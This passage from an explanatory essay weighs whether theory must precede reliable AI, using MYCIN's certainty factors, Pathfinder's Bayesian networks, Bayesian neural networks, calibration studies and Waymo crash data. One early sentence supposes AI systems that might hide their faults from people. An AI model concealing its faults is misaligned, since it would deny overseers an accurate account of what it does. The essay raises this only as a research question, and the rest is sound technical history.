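| Flight | The theory of lift | A way to calculate how wings perform | Practice at control, a theory of flutter |
| Communication | Shannon's theory | A limit on the rate of reliable messages | Codes found partly by experiment, faster computers |
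| Cryptography | Definitions of security | An exact goal | Repeated attempts to break each system |
| Software | Rules for proving programs correct | Better languages and, later, proofs | Reviews, tests and safety margins |

All five technologies worked to some degree before the theory in the table existed, so LeCun is right about what usually comes first. They also became fairly reliable in ordinary use through standards, testing and repair. These histories therefore give little support to the strictest precondition claim, that theory must come before any useful kind of reliability.

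Earlier technologies give more support to a narrower claim, that people need to understand how a system fails once they push it harder or someone attacks it. Boilers at 160 atmospheres, fast aircraft and modern encryption all depended on this understanding. Most of it concerned one kind of failure, such as a crack, a vibration or a repeated message, and engineers could test it on the machines they had. Nobody in these fields waited for anything as general as MIRI's complete account of reasoning.

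Cryptography is probably the closest precedent for AI systems that might hide their faults, because an attacker who breaks a cipher also has a reason to hide the break. It is also where a definition helped most. But Goldwasser and Micali could define their goal as preventing an attacker from guessing, better than chance, which of two messages was encrypted. Nobody has found such a simple test for whether an AI system is trying to do what people want.

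## What probability theory did for expert systems

Defenders of foundations rely most on a precedent from AI itself. Engineers who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s needed a way to handle if-then rules that are only usually right, and many invented their own arithmetic. Probability theorists later found what was wrong with this arithmetic and developed a better method.

Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) recount in *Toward Normative Expert Systems* that the first medical diagnosis programs used Bayes' rule, and that several made more accurate diagnoses than experienced doctors. The programs' makers assumed that each patient had exactly one disease and that, among patients with the same disease, the findings occurred independently of each other. This method, simple Bayes, did well on small problems, but one group of researchers found that its accuracy fell as they added more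 findings. Dropping the independence assumption looked hopeless, because twenty yes-or-no findings have about a million possible combinations, and an expert would have to estimate how often each one occurs in every disease.

### Certainty factors

Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan at Stanford tried to avoid this problem in MYCIN, a program from the mid-1970s that advised doctors on blood infections and later on meningitis. Each uncertain rule had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much a finding should lower or raise belief in a conclusion. If two findings support the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, the combined factor is

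$$x + y - xy$$

Two findings at 0.6 each combine to 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.36, or 0.84. The second finding closes 60% of the gap the first left between belief and certainty.

This is reasonable if the findings are separate pieces of evidence. But suppose the first is a laboratory report and the second is a nurse's note that copies it. The formula still gives 0.84, although the doctor has learned nothing new from the note. Heckerman gives a similar example in *The Certainty-Factor Model* (posted online in 2016). After the Chernobyl accident, someone might have learned from radio, television and a newspaper that thousands of people had died. The formula would combine the three reports in the same way even if they all came from one source.

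A Bayesian calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. A certainty factor of 0.6 corresponds to a ratio of 2.5, so the laboratory report raises the probability of infection from 50% to 71%. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise it to 86%. The nurse's copy leaves it at 71%, because the nurse would copy the report whether or not it was right, which gives the copy a ratio of 1.

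### The hidden assumptions

David Heckerman, then a researcher at Stanford, worked out the translation between the two systems. If *λ* is the likelihood ratio, then

$$CF = \begin{cases} (\lambda-1)/\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \ge 1 \\ \lambda-1 & \text{if } \lambda < 1 \end{cases}$$

With this translation, MYCIN's formula for combining findings is exactly Bayes' rule for independent evidence. For example, two findings with likelihood ratios of 2.5 have a combined ratio of 6.25, which translates back to a certainty factor of (6.25 − 1) / 6.25 = 0.84.

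MYCIN's developers had reached part of this formula by trial and error. Originally the program added up the support for a conclusion and subtracted the evidence against it. Eight or nine supporting rules might give 0.999, and one contrary rule at −0.8 would cut this to 0.199, just below MYCIN's 0.2 threshold for considering a conclusion. In about 1977 the developers started dividing the result by one minus the smaller of the two factors, ignoring signs, which gives 0.199/0.2, or 0.995. They made the change because the old answers looked wrong and the old method needed more storage, but it also brought the formula into line with Bayes' rule. In Heckerman's translation the two sides have ratios of 1,000 and 0.2, which multiply to 200, equivalent to a factor of 0.995.

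So testing could find a faulty formula and even lead to the right one, but it didn't reveal what the formula assumed. *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1985) found that the assumptions are "rarely true in practical applications". The formula requires findings to be independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false, which is usually a stronger requirement than simple Bayes makes.

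Suppose a patient has one of three equally likely diseases, A, B or C. Two symptoms each occur in 90% of patients with B and 10% of patients with C, independently within each disease. Each symptom therefore occurs in half of the patients who don't have A. But any of these patients who has one symptom probably has B, so the chance of also having the other is 82%. A program that uses certainty factors to judge disease A would treat that chance as 50%. Engineers had adopted certainty factors to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of simple Bayes, but certainty factors relied on worse assumptions that were harder to see.

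### Bayesian networks

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed a more efficient way to use probability, called a Bayesian network. It is a diagram in which each node represents an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities directly affect which others. The arrows can't form a loop. Each node has a table of probabilities that depend only on the nodes with arrows into it.

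A three-node network for a house has arrows from "burglary" to "alarm" and from "earthquake" to "alarm". Its probabilities multiply as

$$P(B,E,A)=P(B)\,P(E)\,P(A\mid B,E)$$

In Heckerman's version, the probability of a burglary is 1 in 10,000 and that of an earthquake is 3 in 10,000. The alarm sounds in 95% of burglaries, 20% of earthquakes, 96% of cases with both and 1% of cases with neither. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

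| What the owner knows | Probability of a burglary |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 in 10,000 |
| The alarm is sounding | About 1 in 107 |
| The alarm is sounding and there was an earthquake | About 1 in 2,100 |
| There was an earthquake, but no news of the alarm | 1 in 10,000 |

The earthquake explains the alarm, so the owner has less reason to suspect a burglar. Certainty factors can't handle this properly. One rule would go from earthquake to alarm and another from alarm to burglary, so news of an earthquake would count as strong evidence of a burglary. An engineer could add a rule that an earthquake makes burglary less likely, but that rule would also apply, wrongly, when nobody had heard the alarm. To get every case right, the engineer would need a separate rule for each combination of observations.

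Heckerman's full example also includes a news broadcast and telephone calls from two neighbours, which makes six yes-or-no quantities. A complete table of their combinations would need 63 independent probabilities, but the network needs only 12 because many pairs of quantities have no arrow between them. For example, there is no arrow from the burglary to a neighbour's call. Once the owner knows whether the alarm sounded, knowing whether there was a burglar doesn't change the probability of a call.

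Experts also found it easier to supply the numbers for networks. Doctors are usually more comfortable estimating how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly a symptom points to a disease, partly because the second estimate depends on how common the disease is. MYCIN's rules required the second estimate. With a network, doctors can provide the first, and the program calculates the second using Bayes' rule.

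### Pathfinder

Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases, was the best test of whether this mattered in practice. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California started it in 1983. It covered more than 60 diseases and over 100 features visible under a microscope.

The program's first version used rules of ordinary logic, which ignored uncertainty and led it to ask many irrelevant questions. The second used a simplified form of Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to probability for combining evidence. Bharat Nathwani, the pathologist who supplied the program's medical knowledge, was satisfied with this version. Then his colleagues switched it to simple Bayes without telling him. Heckerman's *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988, online 2013) reports that after a few cases Nathwani asked, "What did you do to the program?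 This is fantastic!"

Some AI researchers argued at the time that the choice of method for handling uncertainty hardly affected a large system. Heckerman tested this by giving three methods the same estimates from an expert. Simple Bayes agreed with the expert more closely than either the Dempster–Shafer method or one closely related to certainty factors. He warned against extending the result to other fields.

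The team then built a Bayesian network that represented how the features depend on each other. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared the network with the simple Bayes version on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A pathologist with less experience of lymph nodes looked at the slides and entered what she saw. Nathwani then rated the probabilities from both versions, in random order and without knowing which version had produced them.

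Nathwani also gave his own probabilities for each case, working from the same list of features. The researchers used these to estimate how much worse off a patient would be with the program's diagnosis than with Nathwani's. They measured the loss in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death.

| Measure | Simple Bayes | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
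| Best diagnosis matched the expert's | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss per case, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |
| Hours to build | About 48 | About 85 |

At Nathwani's own valuation of $20 per micromort, the better diagnoses were worth about $6,000 a case, so the extra work would pay for itself after three patients. But the losses came from only six cases with simple Bayes and three with the network, and the statistical evidence for a difference in loss was fairly weak, much weaker than the evidence for a difference in ratings.

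The theory also doesn't account for all of the improvement. The network scored at least 1.5 points higher in 12 cases, but the pathologist had entered features that depended on each other in only three of these. In five, Nathwani had given better estimates because the network let him break a judgement into parts. For example, he found it easier to estimate the colour of a cell after specifying what kind of cell it was. In two cases, he had learned more about the diseases since building the earlier version.

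The test's most serious limit is that it measured agreement with the person who had supplied the program's knowledge, rather than with the patient's true disease. In a separate study that did use the true disease, the less experienced pathologist misread or missed so many features that the difference between the two versions disappeared. Pathfinder's network combined evidence better, but a user who entered the wrong evidence would still get the wrong diagnosis.

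### How well MYCIN worked without it

MYCIN did very well despite its faulty arithmetic. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) collected ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the rest came from seven Stanford doctors and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

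The evaluators found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford faculty specialists and 62.5% for the best of them. Ten cases is a small sample, and MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two judgements out of 80, but it did no worse than the specialists on this test. Yu and colleagues attributed its performance to its detailed, current medical knowledge and its systematic approach, which didn't leave out rare diseases.

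The exact values of MYCIN's certainty factors seem to have mattered little. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes a 1979 experiment in which William Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded the certainty factors more and more coarsely and reran ten cases. When they allowed only six values from 0 to 1, every treatment stayed the same. With four values, one treatment changed. Even when they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, MYCIN recommended the same treatment in seven cases, although its list of suspected organisms changed in nine.

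Clancey and Cooper changed the factors but kept the formula for combining them, so their experiment didn't test whether double-counting does harm. Buchanan and Shortliffe explain that it probably did little harm in MYCIN because most of the program's conclusions came from a single rule, which left nothing to double-count, and because one drug often works against many organisms. They concede that certainty factors might have worked badly if MYCIN had needed to choose a single best diagnosis. Pathfinder's users needed to distinguish dozens of diseases using many related features, so they had more to gain from a better method of combining evidence.

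The developers knew about the flaws early. Shortliffe described several of them in a January 1976 memo and proposed five alternative models, but the team kept certainty factors, mainly because the program was performing so well. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which he later wrote with Heckerman, recommends switching to Bayesian networks, calling them a promising practical approach that overcomes many of the limitations of certainty factors.

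### Soares and Cannell

Jacob Cannell, who expected progress to come from brain-like neural networks, argued in the comments on MIRI's 2015 essay that AI is a field of approximations, too complicated for much formal analysis. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have said the same, and would have been wrong because they lacked the right tools. Once Pearl and others had formalised graphical models, the family of methods that includes Bayesian networks, "a whole class of ad-hoc solutions were superseded". Soares thought AI still lacked other tools of that importance.

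Cannell answered that graphical models were a key theoretical advance but had "hardly swept the field of expert systems". He remembered them taking over quickly in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. He wrote that complicated hand-built systems dominated other areas, including robotics, computer vision and speech recognition, for decades until neural networks began to replace them.

Cannell is closer to the truth about speed. In 1992, seven years after Heckerman exposed the hidden assumptions, he and his colleagues wrote that certainty factors were still the most popular way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. Pathfinder's commercial version, Intellipath, was a success by the standards of the time. About 200 pathologists used it, and it had editions for other tissues, such as skin and breast. This was a real improvement in one profession, but probabilistic methods were still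 far from dominating expert systems.

However, Cannell's list of holdouts is partly wrong. Most speech recognition systems from the 1980s until neural networks took over used hidden Markov models, a simple kind of Bayesian network. Engineers developed these models separately from Pearl's work, so they are evidence that probability was useful rather than that his networks were influential. Many robots also used Bayesian methods to estimate their position from noisy sensors.

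Soares's broader point also has some support. In the 1970s, capable researchers lacked a good way to represent which facts depend on which, so they wrongly concluded that probability was impractical for large problems. Current theory could have similar gaps.

But the order of events doesn't support the view that theory must be finished before anyone builds. Bayes' rule was two centuries old when MYCIN's developers set it aside, and the idea of drawing causes as a network went back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921. These ideas became useful to Pathfinder's team after they had built a working program, compared several methods on it and found which of their assumptions caused problems.

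## What Bayesian methods did for neural networks

Pathfinder's network had labelled parts, so a pathologist could estimate how often each disease causes each finding. No expert can do the same for a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because individual weights mean nothing to a person. Applying Bayes' rule to these weights produces a Bayesian neural network, which has little in common with a Bayesian network like Pathfinder's except the name. Researchers had been trying to do this for more than 25 years by 2017, when Soares cited the usefulness of Bayesian justifications in modern machine learning. One of the early papers, from 1990, was by John Denker and Yann LeCun, who later called theoretical guarantees overrated.

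### Averaging over networks

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights. A Bayesian treats every possible setting as a hypothesis with a prior, and uses the training data to turn the priors into posteriors. To make a prediction, the Bayesian averages the predictions of all the settings and gives more influence to those with higher posteriors. For weights *w*, training data *D*, a new input *x* and a possible answer *y*,

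$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw$$

Suppose only three networks are possible, and their job is to tell from a photograph whether a mushroom is poisonous.

| Network | Prior | Chance it gave the training labels | Prior × chance | Posterior | Chance that a new mushroom is poisonous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.42 | 60% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.50 | 2% |
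| C | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 90% |

Someone who kept only the most probable network, B, would probably eat the mushroom. The weighted average is about 34%, because A is almost as probable as B and disagrees with it about this photograph. If all three networks had agreed, averaging would have changed very little. The method is attractive for reliability mainly because its predictions should be uncertain where the data leave room for doubt.

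Bayes' rule also gives an interpretation of ordinary training. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct labels, and engineers often add a penalty for large weights. If the prior for each weight is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *α*, then

$$\log p(w\mid D)=\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i,w)-\sum_j\frac{w_j^2}{2\alpha^2}+\text{constant}$$

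Minimising the loss plus the penalty therefore finds the most probable setting of the weights. This Bayesian justification explains what the penalty assumes, but an engineer can use the penalty without knowing it.

The full average is much harder to compute. A network with only 1,000 weights, each limited to ten values, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and modern networks have millions or billions of weights. The average also has no exact formula, so researchers approximate it.

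The Laplace approximation, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in the early 1990s, starts from a network trained in the ordinary way. It measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move from their trained values, and approximates the posterior with a Gaussian that is narrower in directions where the loss rises faster. The Gaussian's full covariance matrix has about *n*²/2 distinct entries for *n* weights, or 5 × 10¹⁷ for a billion weights, so researchers keep only a small part of it.

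Variational inference usually gives each weight its own bell curve, then adjusts the centres and widths until the combined distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. This takes only two numbers per weight, but it ignores correlations between weights. Like the Laplace approximation, it also describes only one peak, although a neural network's posterior has many.

Sampling methods move through the possible weights, spending more time where the posterior is higher, and save a copy of the network at intervals. The user then averages the saved networks' predictions. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate of these methods, moves the weights like a particle sliding over a landscape. It would give exact samples if it ran for long enough, but it uses the whole training set at every step. Langevin dynamics needs less computation because it uses a small batch of data at each step, but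 its samples contain some error.

### Two cheaper methods

In 2017 Guo, Pleiss and colleagues at Cornell found that a much simpler correction often worked very well. Their paper, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, reported that networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a five-layer network of 1990s design had an average gap of 4.9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its gap was 16.5 points.

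Part of the reason is that a large network can learn to classify almost every training example correctly. After that, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the network's error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its probability estimates got worse.

Temperature scaling corrects this after training. A classifier gives each category *k* a score *z*ₖ and converts the scores into probabilities. Engineers divide every score by a single number *T*, called the temperature, before the conversion:

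$$q_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Scores of 4, 2 and 0 become probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2% at a temperature of 1, and 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 2. The order doesn't change, so the network gives the same answers with less confidence. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the best probabilities on data the network did not train on, and finding it takes a fraction of a second.

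Scaling with a single multiplier reduced the 110-layer network's gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.5 points to 1.3. A Bayesian method that corrected the probabilities by averaging over many ways of grouping the predictions reduced it to 5.5 points and took roughly a thousand times as long. The Bayesian method did slightly better on a few other tests, including one with photographs of cars. Guo and colleagues also tried scaling with a separate multiplier for each category, and the multipliers usually came out nearly equal. Their experiments suggested that the networks' overconfidence was a simple fault.

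Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input, so it can't distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed a method that might. They trained several copies of a network on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, then averaged the copies' probabilities. Networks trained this way tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

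On ImageNet, a single network misclassified 22.2% of images, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%. When ensembles trained on handwritten digits were shown letters, those that averaged more networks were less confident in their predictions.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared their method with Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had proposed as a Bayesian approximation that needed little computation. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. Gal and Ghahramani kept it on when the network made predictions, ran the network many times and averaged the results. On the letters, Monte Carlo dropout still gave some answers with very high confidence. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also questioned whether it was Bayesian, because a posterior has to depend on the data and engineers often fix the share of neurons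 to switch off without looking at the data.

### Calibration when the data change

A temperature that suits one set of photographs may not suit another. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large comparison of how well different methods cope with distribution shift in images, text and online advertisements. It cites Rahimi and Recht's call for rigour and is a good example of the experiments they wanted. For the photographs, it used 16 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths each.

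The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Median gap | Gap exceeded in the worst quarter of tests |
|---|---|---|
| One network, uncorrected | 10.2 points | 16.4 points |
| Variational inference on the last layer only | 10.6 points | 14.8 points |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.3 points | 10.9 points |
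| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.2 points | 5.3 points |

Every method became less reliable as the corruption increased, but the ensemble declined much less than the rest. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under heavy corruption, so size alone doesn't explain the ensemble's advantage. Most of the benefit came from its first five networks.

The ranking was different on other data. On rotated or shifted handwritten digits, variational inference did best, even though it was the least accurate method on normal digits. Ovadia and colleagues could not get full variational inference to work well on ImageNet, and its probabilities were very poor on the advertising data. When they randomly replaced some of the information about each advertisement, dropout had the smallest median gap, 8.5 points. Temperature scaling, which had been fitted to normal data, made the probabilities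 worse, with a gap of 11.3 points compared with 9.7 for the uncorrected network.

This comparison favours averaging over many networks, which is the Bayesian way to make predictions. But the most consistent method was one its inventors called non-Bayesian. A Bayesian could reply that variational inference and dropout are crude approximations to the posterior, and that a more accurate one would do better.

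### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues tested that reply in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020). They sampled carefully from the posteriors of two networks, one that classified small photographs into ten categories (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and one that judged whether film reviews were positive. In both cases, the Bayesian average predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way.

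They could improve it by sharpening the posterior, which means raising it to a power and rescaling:

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto p(w\mid D)^{1/T}$$

This *T* is also called a temperature, but it changes how much weight each network gets rather than how confident each one is. At *T* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary posterior. At *T* = 0.1 it in effect counts the prior and every training example ten times. In the mushroom example, network B's share would rise from 50% to 86% and network C's would fall almost to zero. The average chance of poison would fall from 34% to 10%.

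The photograph classifier predicted much better when its posterior was sharpened to temperatures below 0.1, which Bayes' rule does not permit. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect. They found that many earlier papers on Bayesian neural networks had used some form of sharpening, in two cases unintentionally, and they knew of no published work in which an unsharpened posterior had performed well. So researchers had been reporting successes for Bayesian methods that departed from Bayes' rule.

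If the prior and the model of the data are right, no other method using the same data will predict better on average than the Bayesian posterior. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this on small networks with artificial data generated from the prior, where the unsharpened posterior did best. The theory therefore narrowed the possible causes of the fault on real data to the sampling, the prior and the model of the data. This supports Soares's claim that a theory helps people work out how an algorithm could fail.

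Their tests suggested that the sampling was probably not the cause, but the prior looked poor. It gave each weight an independent bell curve, a common choice because it is convenient. When they drew random networks from this prior, each one put nearly all photographs into just a few categories. That is an implausible assumption about photographs, but it is hard to spot by looking at the bell curve for a single weight. Changing the width of the bell curve didn't solve the problem.

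### A much more accurate posterior

The next year, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of the same kind, using 512 of Google's AI chips. Their main run on CIFAR-10 took as much computing as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data, enough to train Wenzel's ordinary network about 300,000 times. They wanted to know what the less demanding methods were approximating, and did not suggest using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in practice.

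Izmailov and colleagues found that their posterior needed no sharpening, and they traced most of the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, the routine practice of flipping and shifting training photographs to add variety. Bayes' rule treats each training example as separate evidence, but ten variations of one photograph contain more information than one photograph and less than ten different ones. MYCIN had a related problem when a nurse's note copied a laboratory report. Counting each photograph only once gives the variations too little weight, which sharpening can partly correct. When Izmailov's group turned off augmentation in Wenzel's program, the effect disappeared.

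Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, agreed that augmentation can cause the cold posterior effect but found that the effect can also occur without it. They produced the effect with a bad prior alone, and with artificial selection of the data. If people keep a photograph only when three labellers independently agree about it, its label represents three opinions, and a posterior that counts it once gives it too little weight. However, the effect did not appear in a real dataset that people had selected this way. They also cited other researchers who had found cold posteriors in a model with an exact solution, so sampling errors can't be the whole explanation.

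On film reviews, Wenzel and colleagues found the cold posterior effect without any data augmentation, but Izmailov and colleagues did not. The disagreement is still unresolved, though it might be because Izmailov and colleagues used a prior that kept the weights much closer to zero.

With augmentation off, the accurate posterior did very well on normal photographs. It did badly on corrupted ones.

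| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 | Same answer as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, uncorrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 83.4% | 71.0% | 85.5% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% | 88.8% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 77.0% | 91.5% |
| Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% | 91.5% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% | 94.0% (between separate runs) |

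Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the most accurate Bayesian method, was no better on corrupted photographs than one ordinary network, and much worse than the approximations that take less computation. Similarly, a more elaborate version of Langevin dynamics agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo more often than the basic version did, 92.7% of the time, but it was less accurate on corrupted photographs, at 76.4%.

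The Bayesian average came out ahead on normal photographs in a fair comparison, but that comparison excluded data augmentation, one of the most useful techniques in image recognition. With augmentation and a somewhat larger training set, Wenzel's ordinary network reached 92.2% on the same test.

### Why the accurate posterior failed

Covariate shift is a kind of distribution shift in which the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a photograph of a dog with noise added should still be labelled "dog". In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) explained why an accurate posterior performs so badly under covariate shift.

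Their simplest example uses handwritten digits. The corner pixels are black in every training image, so their value is always zero. Each weight attached to a corner pixel is therefore always multiplied by zero and never affects a prediction. If *w*_c is one of these weights, and the prior treats it as independent of the others, the training data can't change its probability:

$$p(w_c\mid D)=p(w_c)$$

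Each network that the sampler saves has a random value for this weight, drawn from the prior. This does no harm until an image has something in the corner. If noise raises 100 of these pixels to half brightness, and the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1, the noise adds a random amount to a neuron's input with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √100, or 5. This can easily outweigh the input from the digit. Averaging over many networks doesn't help, because they all react to the noise.

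Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights avoids this problem. A weight that never improves the fit shrinks to zero, so the corners don't affect the finished network's output. The same is true of an ensemble, because its members are ordinary networks.

The same problem arises with any fixed linear relation between inputs. If two neighbouring pixels were equal in every training image, their difference would always be zero, so the data could not limit how strongly a network reacts to that difference. On the most heavily pixelated photographs, a Bayesian average was right 44% of the time and an ordinary network 69%, although the Bayesian average was more than five points better on clean photographs. On digits behind artificial fog, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble was right more than 90% of the time.

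Unlike the prior of the engineer who gave a broken test bench zero probability, this prior allowed good networks, including the one that ordinary training found. It also allowed a vast number of bad networks that fitted the training data equally well, and more images with black corners would never have ruled them out. The posterior was correct from a Bayesian point of view, since the data leave those weights unknown. But a person would assume that a pixel with no use in training should probably have no influence later, and the prior did not include that assumption.

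Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior that keeps the first layer's weights small in directions that the training images don't use, and a second one for corruptions that change an image's average brightness. Both made the Bayesian networks more robust. This is a success for the theory, because the diagnosis led directly to a repair. But nobody had derived the problem in advance, even though the proof takes only a few lines. Researchers found it after an enormous experiment gave an unexpected result. The user also still has to guess which shifts are likely, because the first prior did not fully cover changes in brightness, which required a second.

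The accurate posterior was better at detecting images of an entirely different kind. When Izmailov and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of house numbers, it gave a random photograph higher confidence than a random house number 88% of the time, compared with 85% for an ensemble. A method designed specifically to detect foreign images reached 99%.

### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

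Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov argued in 2020 that ensembles are a form of Bayesian inference. If so, the method that did best in most of Ovadia's tests could count as a success for Bayesian theory. Wilson and Izmailov reasoned that an ensemble's members usually settle on different peaks of the posterior, so averaging them captures variety that an approximation with one peak misses. The large experiment, which they both worked on, gave their argument some support. The ensemble gave the same answer as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 91.5% of normal photographs, compared with 88.8% for variational inference, an accepted Bayesian method.

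Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already given a reason to doubt this view. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate networks is right, and averages them only because nobody knows yet which one. Suppose networks A and B start out equally probable, and each new batch of mushroom photographs doubles the odds in favor of B. After ten batches, B is more than 1,000 times as probable as A and gets almost all the weight. An ensemble would keep weighting them equally. If neither network is right, but A is better on dark photographs and B on bright ones, the equal average could easily be the better choice.

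The results on corrupted photographs also count against a Bayesian explanation for the success of ensembles. If ensembles were robust because they resemble the exact posterior, the most accurate sampler should have been at least as robust, but it was six points worse. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had warned in their original paper that even exact Bayesian averaging might not be robust to this kind of change. Izmailov and colleagues concluded from the success of ensembles that approximations should be closer to the Bayesian ideal. That conclusion fits their results on normal photographs but not on corrupted ones.

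Even a clear yes would show only that theory can explain a method after people have found it, because engineers were already averaging networks to win accuracy contests before anyone tested whether this improved calibration. A useful method that people tried because of the theory would be better evidence that theory guides practice. Monte Carlo dropout is probably the best candidate. Engineers normally switch dropout off once training ends, but Gal and Ghahramani had a Bayesian reason to leave it on. In Ovadia's tests on ImageNet, leaving it on cut the median calibration gap by more than half. So Bayesian ideas have produced at least one practical improvement in calibration, though people might have had the same idea from a simpler view of dropout as an average over many thinned networks.

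### Use in practice and in language models

Bayesian neural networks are rarely deployed in industry. Wenzel and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2020, they knew of "no publicized deployments", though Izmailov and colleagues cite a 2017 paper on one that predicted clicks in Tencent's advertising system. In 2026, the trade-off between cost and quality still kept Bayesian methods from being widely adopted.

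Temperature scaling spread much further because it adds only one parameter to a model of any size. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) describes it as "popular and widely adopted". The theory came well after the practice, and theorists were still studying the method's elementary properties in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), nine years after Guo and colleagues recommended it.

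In 2024 Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues published a position paper arguing that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning. They thought the field had concentrated too much on accuracy and too little on uncertainty, learning from new data over time, and choosing which data to collect. They accepted that the amount of computation required was a serious obstacle and proposed combining Bayesian methods with existing large models.

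An ensemble of ten large language models would need ten times the memory and computing power of one. Variational inference seems to need less, and in 2024 Yuesong Shen and colleagues used an improved version to train a GPT-2-style model from scratch. Their method matched or beat the standard training method with nearly the same amount of computation. This was a large advance on what Ovadia's group achieved in 2019, but GPT-2 dates from that same year and is far smaller than the leading models of 2024.

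Researchers can reduce the computation by applying Bayes' rule to only a small part of the model. Engineers often adapt a language model to a new task by freezing its weights and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. A typical adapter for a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 65,000 weights, compared with about 16.8 million in the grid itself. Adam Yang and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation to adapters for Llama 2, an open model with seven billion weights. Models adapted on small datasets tend to become badly overconfident, and the approximation made them considerably better calibrated.

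This method averages over the adapter's weights but treats the billions of frozen weights as certain. A model could therefore be appropriately uncertain about what it learned from a few thousand new examples but still overconfident about what it learned before.

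## How reliable models have become without a theory

Most widely used AI systems owe little to Bayesian methods or any other theory of how a network should reason. Their developers built them, tested them and fixed what broke. If LeCun and Dewey were right to trust this process, the systems should be getting noticeably more reliable.

### Driverless cars

Driving is a good place to check how reliable models have become, because police and insurers already count crashes. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, has analysed more than 270 million miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel, up to the end of June 2026. The cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That is 841 fewer crashes, or about 185 instead of about 1,026.

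For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95%. Waymo reports this as 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 58 for human drivers and three for its own cars. Three is a small sample. If such crashes happen at random, the true average could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the real reduction could be as low as 85%, which would still be a large improvement, or as high as 99%.

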